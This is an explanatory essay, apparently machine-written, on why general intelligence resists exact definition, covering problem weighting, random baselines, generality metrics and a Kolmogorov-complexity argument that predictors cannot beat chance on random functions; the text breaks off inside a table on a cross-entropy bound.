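# Why general intelligence is hard to define: random functions, random guessing and the choice of problems

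## What a definition of general intelligence has to settle

General intelligence is the ability to do well on many different kinds of problem, including kinds the agent has not met before. Psychologists use the term for whatever explains why people who do well on one sort of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as spatial reasoning. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it for the goal of building a machine with at least the breadth of a human mind, and call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI). Breadth is separate from level of skill. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

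In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found that most describe an agent that deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal there, and adapts when the goal or the environment changes. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Later definitions often use human ability as the standard instead of a wide range of environments. According to *A Definition of AGI* (2025), an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

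These sentences are good enough for conversation but not for settling disputes. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser thinks that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

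### Five choices and a formula

To define general intelligence exactly enough to decide whether agent A is more general than agent B, two people have to agree on the set of problems, the weight of each problem, the score, the baseline and the resources.

Published definitions disagree about which problems a generally intelligent agent must be able to solve. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the definitions into four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Majumdar (2026) notes in *The Relativity of AGI* that an unrestricted set includes problems no algorithm can solve, such as the halting problem (deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop). One could restrict the set to problems an agent could solve, but then, in Majumdar's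 words, "the restriction itself carries all the substantive content". Someone must still decide which tasks to include and what counts as one task, however many levels of generality a definition has. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one proposal with two levels of breadth, narrow and general, and a rival with five, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task.

The weight given to each problem matters as much as the list of problems. Suppose two agents face two yes-or-no problems, on which random guessing is right half the time. Agent A is right 90% of the time on the first problem and 55% on the second, while agent B is right 60% and 75% of the time. A beats guessing by 40 and 5 points, and B by 10 and 25. If both problems count equally, A averages 22.5 points and B 17.5, so A is the more general agent. If the second problem counts three times as much as the first,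 A averages 13.75 points and B 21.25, so B is the more general agent.

Majumdar proves a general version of this. Suppose an agent counts as broad if it succeeds on problems that carry at least 95% of the weight. Moving 6% of the weight, taken proportionally from all the problems, to one problem the agent fails would disqualify it. Majumdar describes the shifts that do this as arbitrarily small, but the proof requires a shift larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5% here.

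A definition also has to specify how to score the agent. The score could be the share of correct answers, the money earned or the number of moves to a win, and it could measure the agent's performance straight away or after practice. The definition must also specify how to combine scores on different problems. The usual way is to average them. A stricter rule takes the agent's worst score on any problem, but then a single hopeless problem added to the set determines the generality of every agent that fails it. Majumdar also defines a rule in between, which takes the score that the agent reaches on all but a small, chosen share of the problems, measured by weight.

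A score means little without a baseline. Being right half the time is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, but far better than guessing on questions with a thousand possible answers. The baseline could be a random guesser, a typical person, or the best possible agent for that problem. Astra's evaluators used a human baseline. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

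The same test shows why the definition has to include resources. On the same ARC-AGI-3 problems, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the test and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Majumdar lists five resources: computation, memory, number of examples, time, and access to outside tools. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet is most concerned about examples and built-in knowledge, because with enough of either an engineer can give a system almost any level of skill. He gives the example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited recorded play, it could master any video game but would be able to do almost nothing else. Time has a similar effect. Legg and Hutter observe in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that an agent that must solve a hard problem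 at once is drawing on experience, while an agent with unlimited time may only need to try solutions blindly, one after another.

With the five choices made, a definition of generality fits on one line:

generality of A = sum over problems f of weight(f) × advantage(A, f)

Here A is the agent, working within the agreed resources, and f ranges over the agreed set of problems. weight(f) is how much problem f counts, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. advantage(A, f) is A's score on f minus the score of the baseline, which from here on is a random guesser. An agent that does only as well as the random guesser has generality 0. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect agent has generality 0.5, because it is always right and the random guesser is right half the time. Problems can all have equal weight only if the set is finite, since infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

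Majumdar arrives at nearly the same expression, an average of performance over problems drawn from a stated distribution. This average also depends on the resource budget, and it uses raw scores without subtracting a baseline. Legg and Hutter's formal measure is also a weighted sum, with more weight on problems with shorter descriptions.

### Problems as answer tables

The word "problem" still needs a precise meaning. In Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent and the environment repeatedly respond to each other. The argument about generality needs only a much simpler kind of problem, in which the agent gets an input and gives an answer of 0 or 1, which is either right or wrong. The rule that determines the correct answer for each input is a function.

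Let the inputs be strings of three bits. There are eight of them, from 000 to 111, so eight answers, one for each input, describe a function completely. Here are three functions.

| Input | Is the last bit 1? | Is the number of 1s odd? | Eight coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
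| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column, read downwards, is a function's answer table. The first is 01010101, the second 01101001 and the third 10011101. Every string of eight bits is the answer table of exactly one function, so there are 2⁸, or 256, functions. The coin-toss column is as much a function as the other two, because it gives every input a definite correct answer. It differs only in that nobody can state its rule without reading out the table.

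A learner sees some rows of the table and has to guess the answers for the remaining inputs, called its unseen inputs. Only the unseen inputs test learning, because a learner with a memory can repeat the answers it has seen.

The number of possible functions grows quickly with input length. With 20-bit inputs, the answer table has 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576, and the number of functions is 2 to the power 1,048,576, which has more than 315,000 digits. Each of these functions corresponds to a string of about a million bits, so questions about what functions are like can be treated as questions about long strings.

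### Kolmogorov complexity

In Python, the 18-character instruction `print("1"*1000000)` produces a string of a million 1s. At eight bits a character, the instruction takes 144 bits. For a string of a million bits that records tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, which takes a million bits plus a few more for the print instruction.

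The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string is Kolmogorov-random, or incompressible, if no program appreciably shorter than the string itself outputs it. Hutter told the magazine Vice that a sequence is random if the best theoretically possible compressor cannot shorten it, because shortening it would mean finding a regularity in it. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but their complexity is low because a short program computes them. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding a short program for a string proves that it is compressible, but failing to find one, even after a long search, does not prove that it is incompressible.

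Program length depends on the language, so the definition has to name one. That language, or the idealised computer that runs it, is called the reference machine. Changing the reference machine has a limited effect, because a program written for one machine will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it, and the interpreter is the same length for every string. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the change raises no string's complexity by more than 10,000 bits, so the million 1s are still far simpler than the million tosses. But 10,000 bits is far more than the differences in complexity between the eight-bit tables above, so Kolmogorov complexity gives almost no useful information about very short strings.

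A function counts as Kolmogorov-random if its answer table is.

### The argument

The argument that general intelligence has no rigorous definition now takes five steps.

1. A general predictor must beat random guessing across problems.
2. Almost all functions are Kolmogorov-random. (There are too few short programs for more than a sliver of the functions to have one.)
3. On such functions, nothing that a learner picks up from examples helps it with the unseen inputs.
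4. So generality over all functions is empty: no agent has any. A usable definition must restrict the set to natural problems, the kinds that occur in the world or that matter to someone.
5. No one has a principled, exact specification of the natural problems.

In the formula, the advantage is zero for nearly every f, so the sum over all functions is about zero for every agent. Nobody knows which other weights to use.

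People make this argument in essays, forum threads and asides, and usually give only part of it. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, answers an essay in which Chollet denied that "general" intelligence exists. He argued that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems", citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a result about averages over all problems. His argument covers the first step and the first half of the fourth, with the theorem in place of the steps about randomness.

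The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines picking a complicated Turing machine (an idealised computer) at random and asking people to predict what it will do. It concludes that they would probably be hopeless at this, and so human beings are far from general. Another post, *is intelligent induction even possible*, asks whether anything could find patterns in raw data of every kind, better than brute force and with no built-in assumptions. The worry is that the ideal pattern is the shortest program that produces the data, and no general method can compute that program's length.

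Researchers have also made parts of this argument in academic papers, and they draw different conclusions from it. Majumdar concludes that "this agent is an AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker names a set of problems, a distribution over them, a score and a budget. Goldfeder and colleagues would give up the term. They add that an agent which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, and they propose that the field aim at fast adaptation to important tasks instead. Chollet, in his 2019 paper, keeps the word "general" but treats generality as a matter of degree within a chosen scope. He chooses human tasks as the scope and grants that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

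## Measuring a predictor against random guessing

The argument starts with the claim that a general predictor must beat random guessing across problems. Here, "random guessing" has two meanings and "across problems" has at least four.

### Coin tossers and randomly drawn predictors

A random predictor can be a procedure that tosses a fair coin for each answer, so its answers can change each time it takes a test. It can also be a procedure drawn at random from the set of all predictors, each equally likely. This second kind involves no chance after the draw, so it gives the same answers every time.

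If a learner sees four of the eight answers of a function on three-bit inputs, there are 2⁴, or 16, ways to answer the other four. The coin tosser gives each of these with probability 1/16, and so does a predictor drawn at random. On average, both get two answers right. But there is a 1/16 chance that the drawn predictor is right on all four unseen inputs, in which case it will be right every time it takes the test.

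"Better than random" can mean scoring above the coin tosser's long-run average of 50%, or scoring above most randomly drawn predictors. The second comparison depends on the length of the test. About 18% of randomly drawn predictors get at least 55 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, but fewer than one in a thousand get at least 550 of 1,000.

In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) use this spread to judge language models. Researchers often try many versions of a prompt and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno argue that it is fair to compare that result with the best of equally many random predictors. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten coin tossers is right 57.5% of the time on average. In 288 experiments with small language models, the best of up to 200 prompts beat the usual chance level 255 times, but in 56 of those it did not beat the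 best of as many random predictors.

From here on, "the random guesser" means the coin tosser. A predictor beats it if the predictor's expected score is higher, so a higher score from a lucky run does not count.

### Accuracy and logarithmic loss

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. If the correct answers are 0, 1, 0, 0 and a predictor answers 0, 1, 1, 0, its accuracy is 3/4, or 75%.

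Accuracy ignores confidence. Logarithmic loss takes it into account: the predictor gives a probability to each possible answer, and its loss on a question, in bits, is

loss = −log₂(probability it gave to the correct answer)

The loss on a question is zero if the predictor gave the correct answer a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and infinite if it gave 0. The score is the average loss per question, and lower is better. Suppose that a cautious predictor and a bold one both give the highest probability to the correct answer on three questions out of four.

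| Predictor | Probability for its favoured answer | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 75% | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| Bold | 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.67 |
| Random guesser | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cautious and the bold predictor both have an accuracy of 75%, but the bold one has a worse logarithmic loss than the random guesser. For this score, the random guesser has to give each answer a probability of 50%, because if it tossed a coin and gave the result a probability of 100%, its first mistake would make its loss infinite. With 50% on each answer, its loss is always 1 bit. A predictor's advantage is therefore 1 bit minus its average loss, which is 0.19 bits for the cautious predictor and −0.67 bits for the bold one.

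### Four tests of generality

A predictor might have to pass any of these tests to count as beating random guessing across problems:

- Average: its weighted average advantage is above zero.
- Majority: it beats chance on problems that carry more than half the weight.
- Every problem: it beats chance on each problem in the set.
- Best of all: its average score is higher than that of every other predictor.

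(If every possible function counts equally, no predictor's accuracy passes any of them, for reasons that belong with the no-free-lunch theorems.)

A predictor that beats chance on every problem also passes the average and majority tests. Passing one of those two does not guarantee passing the other. Take four equally weighted yes-or-no tasks and two predictors, A and B, with these accuracies in percent:

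| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Tasks above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 61.25 | 1 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 4 |

A has the higher average advantage, 11.25 points against B's 5, but it does no better than chance on three of the four tasks and so fails the majority test. B beats chance on all four tasks. A third predictor, with scores of 51, 51, 51 and 30, would pass the majority test but fail the average test, because its average of 45.75 is below 50.

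Average performance measures a predictor's total advantage, and breadth measures how many problems it has an advantage on. A single high score can make up for any number of zeros in an average, but it adds only one to a count. Reweighting the tasks cannot change B's average, because B scores the same on every task, but A's average drops below B's when Task 1 has less than a ninth of the total weight.

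Published schemes for grading AI systems differ on this point. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues look at the minimum level a system reaches across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at the number and diversity of the tasks it masters. Many AI benchmarks now use larger and more varied sets of tasks, but Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, considers it unclear whether the methods that perform best on them are also the most general.

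Counting tasks can also mislead, because lucky guesses count as successes. On a test of 100 questions, a coin tosser gets more than 50 right about 46% of the time, so counting every score above 50% as a success would credit the coin tosser with beating chance on nearly half of all tasks. B's 55% is only meaningful if each task has many questions.

The best-of-all test has a different problem. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, point out that for any fixed set of questions, some list of answers is entirely right, and a predictor could output that list without looking at the questions. They compare it to a broken clock, which is right twice a day. On a single problem, then, a predictor can at best tie with this list. The test becomes interesting only over many problems, because a list that is perfect for one function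 is wrong on every question for the opposite function. To fix this, Pries and colleagues average over all orders of the questions, so that a list cannot win by happening to match one order.

Between averaging and counting there are stricter kinds of average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability hide the lack of another. Fourati uses the generalised mean of n scores:

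mean with exponent p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the result is the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p decreases toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of the results for all p from −1 to 1. In an earlier test of ten cognitive abilities, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had an ordinary average of 58%. On Fourati's measure it gets 24%, largely because it scored zero on storing long-term memories.

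A still beats B when these stricter averages are applied to the raw scores, with a geometric mean of 58.7 and a harmonic mean of 56.7, against 55 for B. Subtracting the 50% that a coin would get changes A's scores to 45, 0, 0 and 0. Their geometric mean is 0, so B wins with 5. Subtracting the same baseline from everyone never changes who wins on an ordinary average, but it can reverse the result on a stricter one, so the zero point has to be meaningful.

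### A random agent as the zero point

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set the zero point at the score of an agent that acts at random. They were trying to turn Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence into a practical test. In that definition, rewards are never negative, and even a random agent collects some. Every agent's total rises as the test runs longer, so a high total can come from skill or just from a long test. In one of their examples, a robot that always presses the same one of three buttons collects a third of the available reward.

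Their solution has two parts. Each reward r may range from −1 to 1, and the environments must be balanced, which means that a random agent's expected total is zero:

E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) = 0 for the random agent

An agent's score in an environment is then its average reward per step, so the score no longer rises automatically with the length of the test. They argue that without a common zero, one would have to calibrate each environment's results before comparing or combining them.

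They work through an example with three buttons, one for each of three cells. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing a button earns 1 if its cell holds the white ball, −1 if it holds the black ball, and 0 if it is empty. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The first cell holds the white ball in two of them and is empty in the other two.

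| Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always presses button 1 | 1/2 |
| Always presses button 2 | −1/4 |
| Always presses button 3 | −1/4 |
| Presses at random | 0 |

A robot that follows the white ball earns 1. The environment is balanced, but a robot that never looks at the balls can get half of the top score by pressing button 1.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also exclude environments in which the agent reaches a point where nothing it does can change its rewards. An environment with random observations and rewards is similarly useless to them because all agents do about equally well in it.

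### Generality apart from ability

Hernández-Orallo later stopped trying to combine ability and generality in one number. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) compares two agents on five tasks. The first scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the second scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the variance of the scores is 0.002 for the first agent and 0.16 for the second. If generality were 1 divided by the variance, their generalities would be 500 and 6.25.

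Low variance in scores across tasks is a poor definition of general intelligence because tasks differ in difficulty. A sensible agent does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, and this alone makes its scores uneven. If answers are only right or wrong, the variance also adds no information beyond the share of right answers, p, because it equals p(1 − p).

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore start from difficulty. On their definition, a fully general agent solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. Let h be difficulty and ψ(h) the agent's average score on problems of difficulty h. Then:

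capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

moment M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality Γ = 1/S

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. The moment M is larger when the successes are at higher difficulties. Among agents of equal capability, M is smallest for one that solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing above it. For that agent M is Ψ²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite.

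Three invented agents, facing problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, show how this works. The last column gives a rescaled version of generality that runs from −1 to 1. (The published formula for it takes the square root of a number that is negative for the more general agents, so it works only if one takes the root of the number's size and then restores the sign.)

| Agent | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Rescaled generality |
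|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Is right half the time at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves everything above 5 and nothing below | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

On yes-or-no questions, the agent that is right half the time could be guessing at random. Its rescaled generality is 0, as one would hope, but its capability is 5 out of a possible 10, because these formulas do not subtract the score expected from guessing. This generality measures how reliably an agent solves easier problems before it fails on harder ones, which is different from breadth in the example of A and B. If B were right 55% of the time at every difficulty, its rescaled generality would be 0, the same as that of an agent that was right 90% of the time at every difficulty.

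The 2021 study found that capability and generality do not always rise together. When 496 people tried to solve 23 mazes, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality was only 0.03, and about 13% of the people did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. On puzzles that ask for a missing letter in a series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the 48 human participants. The programs solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed on easy series of other kinds. In an object-recognition task, the two measures had a correlation of 0.92, though Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the experiment's design produced this correlation.

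*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) uses these curves to discuss how to evaluate AI models. Two systems with the same average score are not equivalent if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

### Adding scores from unlike tasks

An average treats a point on one task as worth the same as a point on another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask why a score of 0.75 on one task should be commensurate with 0.75 on another, and say that such scores almost never are. Part of the trouble is that chance levels differ, and there is a standard correction for that:

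corrected score = (score − chance) / (perfect score − chance)

Rescaling accuracy so that chance scores 0 and perfection scores 1 turns 55% into 0.1 on yes-or-no questions and 0.4 on questions with four options. Scores between 0 and 1 may still not be comparable across tasks. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 might take an afternoon's practice on one task and years of research on another. Logarithmic loss measures every task in bits, but a bit of information about tomorrow's weather and a bit about the next letter in a sentence can differ in difficulty and value. The weights in the formula for generality could compensate for such differences, but someone has to choose them.

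Measuring everything on a scale of difficulty means that someone must choose the scale. Hernández-Orallo notes that merely switching to a logarithmic scale changes an agent's measured capability. The choice of scale can also change the ranking. The 2021 study compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When difficulty meant the share of a flower's nearest neighbours that belong to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When difficulty meant the number of yes-or-no steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, which is a quite different type of program.

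The majority and every-problem tests do not add scores. They check only whether each score is above chance. The majority test still depends on how the tasks are divided. If Task 1 in the example were split into four tasks, A would beat chance on four tasks out of seven and pass. The every-problem test does not have this weakness, but, as with a worst-score rule, one hopeless problem can decide the result.

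### When chance is too low a bar

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Murphy (1996) recounts the exchange in *The Finley Affair*.

| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
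|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's corrected score depends on the baseline. It is 0.93 against a coin toss. It is 0.36 against someone who forecasts tornadoes at random but as often as Finley did, and who would be right 94.7% of the time. It is −0.86 against the rule of always forecasting "no tornado". The 0.36 figure also appears in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body.

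Yet Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and the constant rule predicts none. Gilbert's measure counts correct tornado forecasts, subtracts the number expected from random forecasts made at Finley's rate, and divides the result by the most Finley could have gained in the same way. Finley scores 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random one the rest, and used the infallible forecaster's share as the score. This share equals the fraction of tornadoes that Finley predicted minus the fraction of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm, 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. The constant rule scores 0 on both measures.

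The same problem still comes up with AI models. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) describes a model that uses first-person photographs of where people eat to predict how open they are to changing their diet. The model beat random guessing on all six questions, but on two of them it did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Pries and colleagues argue that any new model should at least beat the best predictor that ignores its inputs. When the measure is accuracy, that predictor always gives the more common answer.

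Switching to logarithmic loss does not remove the problem. A forecaster who always gave tornadoes a probability of 1.8%, their actual frequency in Finley's data, would lose only 0.13 bits per forecast, against 1 bit for the random guesser. This forecaster knows that tornadoes are rare but cannot tell a dangerous day from a safe one.

The first step of the argument is that beating chance is necessary for generality. The low bar does not weaken this step, because if no predictor can beat random guessing on some set of problems, none can beat a stronger baseline there either. The low bar causes trouble only for someone who takes a score above chance as proof that an agent is general.

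## Why almost all functions are Kolmogorov-random, and why that defeats prediction

On almost every function, no predictor of limited size can beat random guessing by more than a small margin. The proof counts the short programs and shows how to turn any successful predictor for a function into a compressed version of the function's answer table.

### Counting the short programs

Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes an imaginary company that advertises software able to compress every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size. Such software is impossible because every file needs its own compressed version, and there are far fewer short files than long ones. If two files shared a compressed version, the software could restore only one of them.

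The same reasoning applies to answer tables. There are 2ᴺ possible tables of N answers. A program, like a table, is a string of bits, and the number of strings with at most N − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−k) = 2^(N−k+1) − 1

Each program outputs at most one table. So fewer than 2^(N−k+1) tables have a program that is shorter than the table by k bits or more. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives their share of all tables:

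share of tables compressible by k bits or more < 2^(1−k)

There are only 63 strings of five bits or fewer, so at most 63 of the 256 eight-bit tables can be compressed by three bits or more. The choice of programming language affects which tables have short programs, but this limit holds in every language.

With ten-bit inputs, the table has 1,024 bits and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, a number with 309 digits.

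| Bits saved, at least | Longest program allowed | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,014 bits | fewer than 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 1,004 bits | fewer than 1 in 524,288 |
| 100 | 924 bits | fewer than 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 512 (half the table) | 512 bits | fewer than 1 in 6 × 10¹⁵³ |

If a table counts as compressible only when it can be shortened by at least 20 bits, then more than 99.9998% of functions on ten-bit inputs are Kolmogorov-random.

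The limit does not depend on N, so a saving of 20 bits is as rare among tables of a billion bits as among tables of a thousand. A saving of a fixed percentage becomes rarer as tables grow, because it amounts to more bits. One per cent of a 1,024-bit table is about 10 bits, and fewer than one table in 512 is compressible by that much. With 20-bit inputs, the table has 1,048,576 bits. One per cent of that is about 10,486 bits, and fewer than one table in 10³¹⁵⁶ is compressible by that much.

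A program that prints a table outright is only a few bits longer than the table, so complexity has an upper limit too. Shen proves that, for any length n, more than 99% of strings of n bits have a complexity within a fixed number of bits of n.

*New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* calls incompressible strings "patternless". A pattern in this sense is anything a short program can exploit, whether or not a person would notice it. A table in which 60% of the answers are 0 has a pattern, even if the zeros are scattered without any order.

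### From prediction to compression

A pattern that helps predict answers makes some answers more likely than others, and a code can give the likely answers shorter descriptions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the many theorems that make this link between prediction and compression precise. For answer tables, the link implies a simple limit on accuracy.

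Suppose a predictor's program is K bits long, including any data or trained parameters it uses. It answers all N inputs and is right on a fraction 1/2 + e of them. Anyone with the program and a list of its errors can rebuild the whole table by running the program on every input and flipping the wrong answers.

This saves space only if the list is short. With a million inputs, it takes 20 bits to name one of them, so naming 400,000 errors one by one would take 8 million bits, eight times as much as the table itself. Numbering all the possible error lists and storing the number of the right one takes much less space. If a predictor makes at most one error on a table of eight answers, there are only nine possible lists (no error, or an error in one of eight places), and a number from 1 to 9 fits into four bits.

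Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give the general limit. When δ is at most 1/2, at most 2^(N·H(δ)) strings of N bits differ from a given string in a fraction δ of places or fewer, where

H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

The binary entropy H(δ) rises from 0 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1/2. If a predictor is wrong on a fraction δ of N inputs, listing its errors takes about N·H(δ) bits. Here are the totals for a 10,000-bit predictor and a table of a million answers.

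| Accuracy | Error list (bits) | Program and list (bits) | Compared with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 998,846 | 1,008,846 | 8,846 longer |
| 55% | 992,774 | 1,002,774 | 2,774 longer |
| 60% | 970,951 | 980,951 | 19,049 shorter |
| 75% | 811,278 | 821,278 | 178,722 shorter |
| 90% | 468,996 | 478,996 | 521,004 shorter |

A 10,000-bit program with 60% accuracy would shorten the table by 19,049 bits, and by the counting argument fewer than one table in 2¹⁹⁰⁴⁸ can be compressed that much. So for practically every function with a million inputs, no such program exists.

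For an incompressible table, the program and the error list together must take up at least about N bits:

K + N·H(1/2 − e) ≥ N

This rearranges to 1 − H(1/2 − e) ≤ K/N. The left-hand side is never smaller than 2e²/ln 2. (That follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about how far apart two probability distributions can be.) The advantage e therefore has a cap:

e ≤ √((ln 2 / 2) × K/N) ≈ √(0.35 K/N)

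The formula leaves out some small terms. The decoder's instructions add a fixed number of bits, and marking where the program ends and the error list begins adds about 2 log₂ K bits, or 27 bits for a 10,000-bit program.

With K = 10,000, the cap on accuracy is 55.9% for a table of a million answers and 50.2% for a table of a billion. Making the table four times as long halves the possible advantage over guessing. Accuracy also has a matching floor, because reversing all the answers of a predictor that was right 40% of the time would make it right 60% of the time.

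### What a learner gets from examples

For any table, including an incompressible one, there are 10,000-bit programs that do better than 50%. One such program splits a million answers into 10,000 blocks of 100 and stores the more common answer in each block. If the table comes from coin tosses, this program is right about 54% of the time. A result of Vereshchagin and Vitányi about covering the set of all strings implies that a more efficient encoding comes close to the cap of 55.9% for every table.

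Such a program is an approximate copy of the table, and only someone who has already seen all the answers can write it. A learner has to predict the outputs for inputs it hasn't seen, so the proof needs a small change to cover learning.

Let a learner's program be L bits long before it has seen any examples. It then sees m of the answers and guesses the other U. To store the table, write down the learner's program, the m seen answers exactly as they are, and a list of the learner's errors on the U unseen inputs. To rebuild it, show the learner the m answers, let it guess the rest and correct its errors. If the table is incompressible, then

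L + m + U·H(1/2 − e) ≥ m + U

The m on each side cancels, which leaves the same cap as before with L and U in place of K and N:

e ≤ √(0.35 L/U)

For a given number of unseen answers, the cap is the same whether the learner has seen ten examples or ten million. This assumes that whoever chose the examples did so without regard to the answers, since otherwise the choice could carry information about the unseen answers.

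A 10,000-bit learner that has seen half of a Kolmogorov-random table of a billion yes-or-no answers can be right on at most 50.3% of the other half. The limit is slightly above 50% because there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible learners of that length, and a few will happen to suit the table. If someone picks a learner first and then fills in the table by tossing coins, the learner's accuracy on the 500 million unseen answers will almost certainly be within 0.01 percentage points of 50%.

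Luck matters more when there are few unseen answers. If there are ten, any given set of guesses is entirely right for one function in 1,024. This is consistent with the cap, because avoiding ten errors saves only ten bits, far less than the length of the learner's program. Incompressible tables must also contain stretches that look regular. Shen asks readers to prove that the longest run of zeros in an incompressible string grows in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length. In a typical table of a million answers, this run is about 19 zeros long. A predictor that always answers 0 gets that whole stretch right, but it cannot find such stretches in advance.

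A learner also can't beat chance by answering only when it is confident. The mathematician Richard von Mises considered this strategy around 1910, when he tried to define a random sequence. A gambler watching a coin might use the tosses so far to decide whether to bet on the next one. Shen proves that if an infinite sequence is random and the gambler's rule is computable, the tosses the gambler bets on are either finite in number or form another random sequence, in which heads come up half the time in the long run. In the interview with Vice, Hutter concludes that an agent could learn nothing from an algorithmically random string.

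### The cap for logarithmic loss

The cap on accuracy has a counterpart for predictors that give probabilities. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove it for any number of possible answers, which they call classes. Take n inputs and give each one a label, drawn at random from C equally likely classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

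CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

CE(p) is the classifier's cross entropy, its average logarithmic loss per label. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so a loss of one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of labels | 1,000,000 |
| ln C | Loss of a guesser that gives every class the same probability | 0.693 |
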